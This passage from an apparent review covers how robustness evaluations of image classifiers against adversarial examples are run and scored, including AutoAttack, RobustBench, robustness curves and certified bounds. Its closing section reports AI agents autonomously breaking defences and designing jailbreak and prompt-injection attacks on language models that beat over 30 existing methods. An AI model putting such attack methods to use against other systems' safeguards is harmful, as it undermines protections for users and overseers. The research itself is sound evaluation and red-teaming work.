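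*Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) argues more broadly that looking for signs of gradient masking doesn't show what has happened to the loss surface. One way to examine the surface is to plot the loss at a grid of points along two directions from an image. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) did this for a randomised defence and found a surface full of spikes. Fixing the randomness made the surface much smoother, but it still had a significant local minimum where an attack could get stuck. According to the paper, this plot and one other existing test would have given strong evidence that the defence's original evaluation was untrustworthy. Masking can therefore go unnoticed because evaluators don't run existing tests, as well as because checklists miss it.

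### AutoAttack and RobustBench

AutoAttack, the standard test that needs no tuning, combines four attacks:

- Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss.
- Auto-PGD with the logit-ratio loss.
- FAB, a minimum-norm attack that uses gradients.
- Square, which changes random square patches of the image and keeps the changes that help, using only the model's scores.

AutoAttack runs its attacks in sequence, each on the images that the earlier ones failed on, so the amount of computation depends on the model. On the 13 defences that Scionis and colleagues used for their final tests, it needed between 192 and 6,691 forward and backward passes per image under the maximum norm.

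The four attacks complement each other. The logit-ratio loss works on very confident models, where cross-entropy stalls, and Square, which uses no gradients, works on some models with masked gradients. RobustBench therefore marks an evaluation as possibly flawed if Square finds a lower robust accuracy than the gradient-based attacks do. Pintor and colleagues point out that this check won't catch every flaw, because adversarial examples are harder to find without gradients.

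A fixed set of attacks can't be tailored to the components of each defence. When Pintor and colleagues ran the two Auto-PGD attacks separately on the k-winners-take-all defence, robust accuracy was 35% and 28%, compared with 9% under their repaired attack. On random input transformations, it was 12% under each Auto-PGD attack and 0% under the repaired one. Both defences call for an attack that averages gradients, which neither Auto-PGD attack does. The full AutoAttack might have done better than either Auto-PGD attack alone.

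AutoAttack has a separate version for randomised models that averages gradients. Habibi, Ziu and colleagues (2026), in *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, used it to test a network whose internal units behave like coupled oscillators that start in random states. The network's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 was 76.63% when the attack averaged 20 gradients at each step. They also ran PGD with up to 100 steps, Square, and attacks transferred from another network, so developers now include checks of this kind when they present a new defence.

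The oscillator network scored 76.63% under the randomised version of AutoAttack, compared with 71.29% for the purifier DiffPure. Du and colleagues' attack, which used exact gradients through the whole purifier, reduced DiffPure's score to 41.76%. A high score under the randomised version of AutoAttack can therefore be about 30 points too high. The oscillator network is a different kind of model and may not have the same problem, but its score won't be strong evidence of robustness until the network has been tested with an attack designed for it.

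RobustBench ranks models by their robust accuracy under AutoAttack, with separate leaderboards for the maximum and Euclidean norms. In Bunzel's 2026 review of the leaderboard, the best CIFAR-10 model at 8/255 has a robust accuracy of 75.28%. The oscillator network's figure is slightly higher, but Habibi and colleagues treat leaderboard results only as context because those models faced the standard version of AutoAttack.

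### Robustness curves

RobustBench measures each model at one budget per norm. A robustness curve, ρ(ε), gives the robust accuracy at every budget ε. One run of a minimum-norm attack gives the whole curve.

Curves also make it possible to score attacks. Cinà and colleagues ran many attacks on the same model and kept, for each image, the smallest successful change that any of them found. Scionis and colleagues call the resulting curve the attack frontier. AttackBench's optimality score, which they call the optimality index, measures how close an attack's own curve comes to the frontier:

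index = (ρ(0) · ε_min − A) / (ρ(0) · ε_min − A*)

Here ρ(0) is the accuracy on unaltered images, and ε_min is the smallest budget at which the frontier reaches zero. A is the area under the attack's curve from 0 to ε_min, and A* is the area under the frontier over the same range. Stronger attacks have a smaller A.

Suppose a model classifies five images correctly, and the smallest changes that any attack found for them are 3, 5, 9, 14 and 20 levels. Then ρ(0) is 1, ε_min is 20, and A* is the average change, 10.2. Another attack needs 3, 6, 9, 18 and 24 levels. The area is measured only up to ε_min, so the last image counts as 20 and A is 11.2. The index is (20 − 11.2) / (20 − 10.2), or about 90%.

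In Cinà and colleagues' AttackBench tests, none of the 102 attack implementations scored 100%, which is a good reason to combine attacks. On five CIFAR-10 models under the maximum norm, a targeted version of Auto-PGD had the highest average score, 97.6%. The fast gradient sign method scored 62.9%, among the worst, although it could fool the models on nearly every image if the change was large enough. It took about 8 seconds, while Auto-PGD took 626.

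### Combining minimum-norm attacks

In July 2026, Scionis and colleagues used the index to build sets of minimum-norm attacks. Their algorithm starts with no attacks and repeatedly gives more computation to whichever attack raises the average index most per extra pass through the model. It stops at a total of 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000 forward and backward passes per image. They built the sets using 17 defences and tested them on 13 others.

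The table compares the largest sets with AutoAttack on those 13 defences. The middle columns show the number of defences on which the new set did at least as well as AutoAttack.

| Norm | Optimality index | Robust accuracy at the usual budget | Average difference in robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of absolute changes | 13 of 13 | 10 of 13 | 0.6 points lower |
| Euclidean | 12 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 1.5 points lower |
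| Maximum | 10 of 13 | 5 of 13 | 0.2 points higher |

The new sets are clearly stronger under the Euclidean norm. The largest gap was on an ImageNet model, whose robust accuracy was 20.3% under AutoAttack and 15.5% under the new set. Under the maximum norm at the usual budget, AutoAttack is still slightly stronger. The index comparison is less direct than the accuracy comparison because AutoAttack doesn't produce a curve, so Scionis and colleagues had to reconstruct one from runs at ten budgets.

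The two methods agreed to within 0.5 points at 8/255 on all 20 CIFAR-10 models. This suggests the standard figures for such models are fairly stable, even though unlimited attacks sometimes fail on them.

Rankings are less stable when the budget changes. Scionis and colleagues ranked the models by robust accuracy under AutoAttack at ten different budgets. Of the 20 CIFAR-10 models, 17 moved at least five places under the Euclidean norm, and all ten ImageNet models moved at least two under the maximum norm. They found only one pair that changed order under the maximum norm at a budget larger than the usual one, so most of the movement under that norm probably happens at smaller budgets, where accuracy on unaltered images matters more.

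Changing the norm can matter even more. The CIFAR-10 model that ranked first over the whole curve under the maximum norm had been trained with that norm, but it ranked in the bottom half under each of the other three norms tested.

The attack frontier is only the best result of the attacks tried. An index of 100% means no other attack in the pool did better, but a new attack could still lower the curve. The pool contains only gradient-based attacks, so Scionis and colleagues warn that it doesn't faithfully evaluate defences that mask their gradients. If every attack in the pool fails for the same reason, they can all look nearly optimal.

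A certified bound is a proven lower bound on robust accuracy, so it holds even against attacks that nobody has invented yet. If an attack appears to break a certified image, either the proof or the code must contain an error. However, proven figures are much lower than measured ones. In Tramèr's 2022 comparison, a CIFAR-10 classifier had a proven robust accuracy of 33% at 8/255, less than half of what the best RobustBench model scores under AutoAttack. Carlini and colleagues explain that most certification methods also need networks designed for them, and that the proofs cover only the images checked, not the new images a model will receive in use.

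### Can AI systems break defences on their own?

Much of the work of finding a weak attack is reading someone else's code and working out why the gradients are useless. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models can do this without help. It includes 51 implementations of published defences and 24 simpler ones from a course on evaluating robustness. An AI agent received the code and 1,000 images, and succeeded if its altered images cut the defended model's accuracy to less than half.

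The agent had to run the defended model, make it differentiable, attack it with the fast gradient sign method, and then extend that into an iterative attack. The one-step attack tested whether the gradient pointed in a useful direction. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the agent ran 31 of the 51 published defences, made 22 differentiable, completed the one-step attack on 13, and broke 11 (21%).

Many of the failures were ordinary software problems. The language models broke none of the 16 defences written for an old version of the TensorFlow library, because they kept calling functions that version didn't have. Other failures involved gradient masking. In one case, the agent replaced a step that had no derivative with an invented gradient unrelated to the model's answer. When the one-step attack worked but the iterative one failed because of masked gradients, the agent never found the right fix.

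The simpler defences were easier to break, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 18 of the 24. In a version of the paper published later that year, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) reported higher success rates for a group of agents working together, which broke 87% of the simpler defences and 37% of the published ones. These successes don't prove that the original defences fail, because halving a model's accuracy is a lenient standard and some of the implementations were simplified or may have had poor settings.

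AI systems have improved a lot since those tests, so 37% is probably well below what they can do now. In *Claudini* (2026), agents designed new attacks on language models. They started with a library of existing methods and their results, then repeatedly proposed, wrote and tested improvements with no human involved. Their algorithms significantly outperformed more than 30 existing methods at jailbreaking and at prompt injection, which hides instructions in text that a model reads. Agents without the library did much worse, so the new attacks relied heavily on earlier human ideas.
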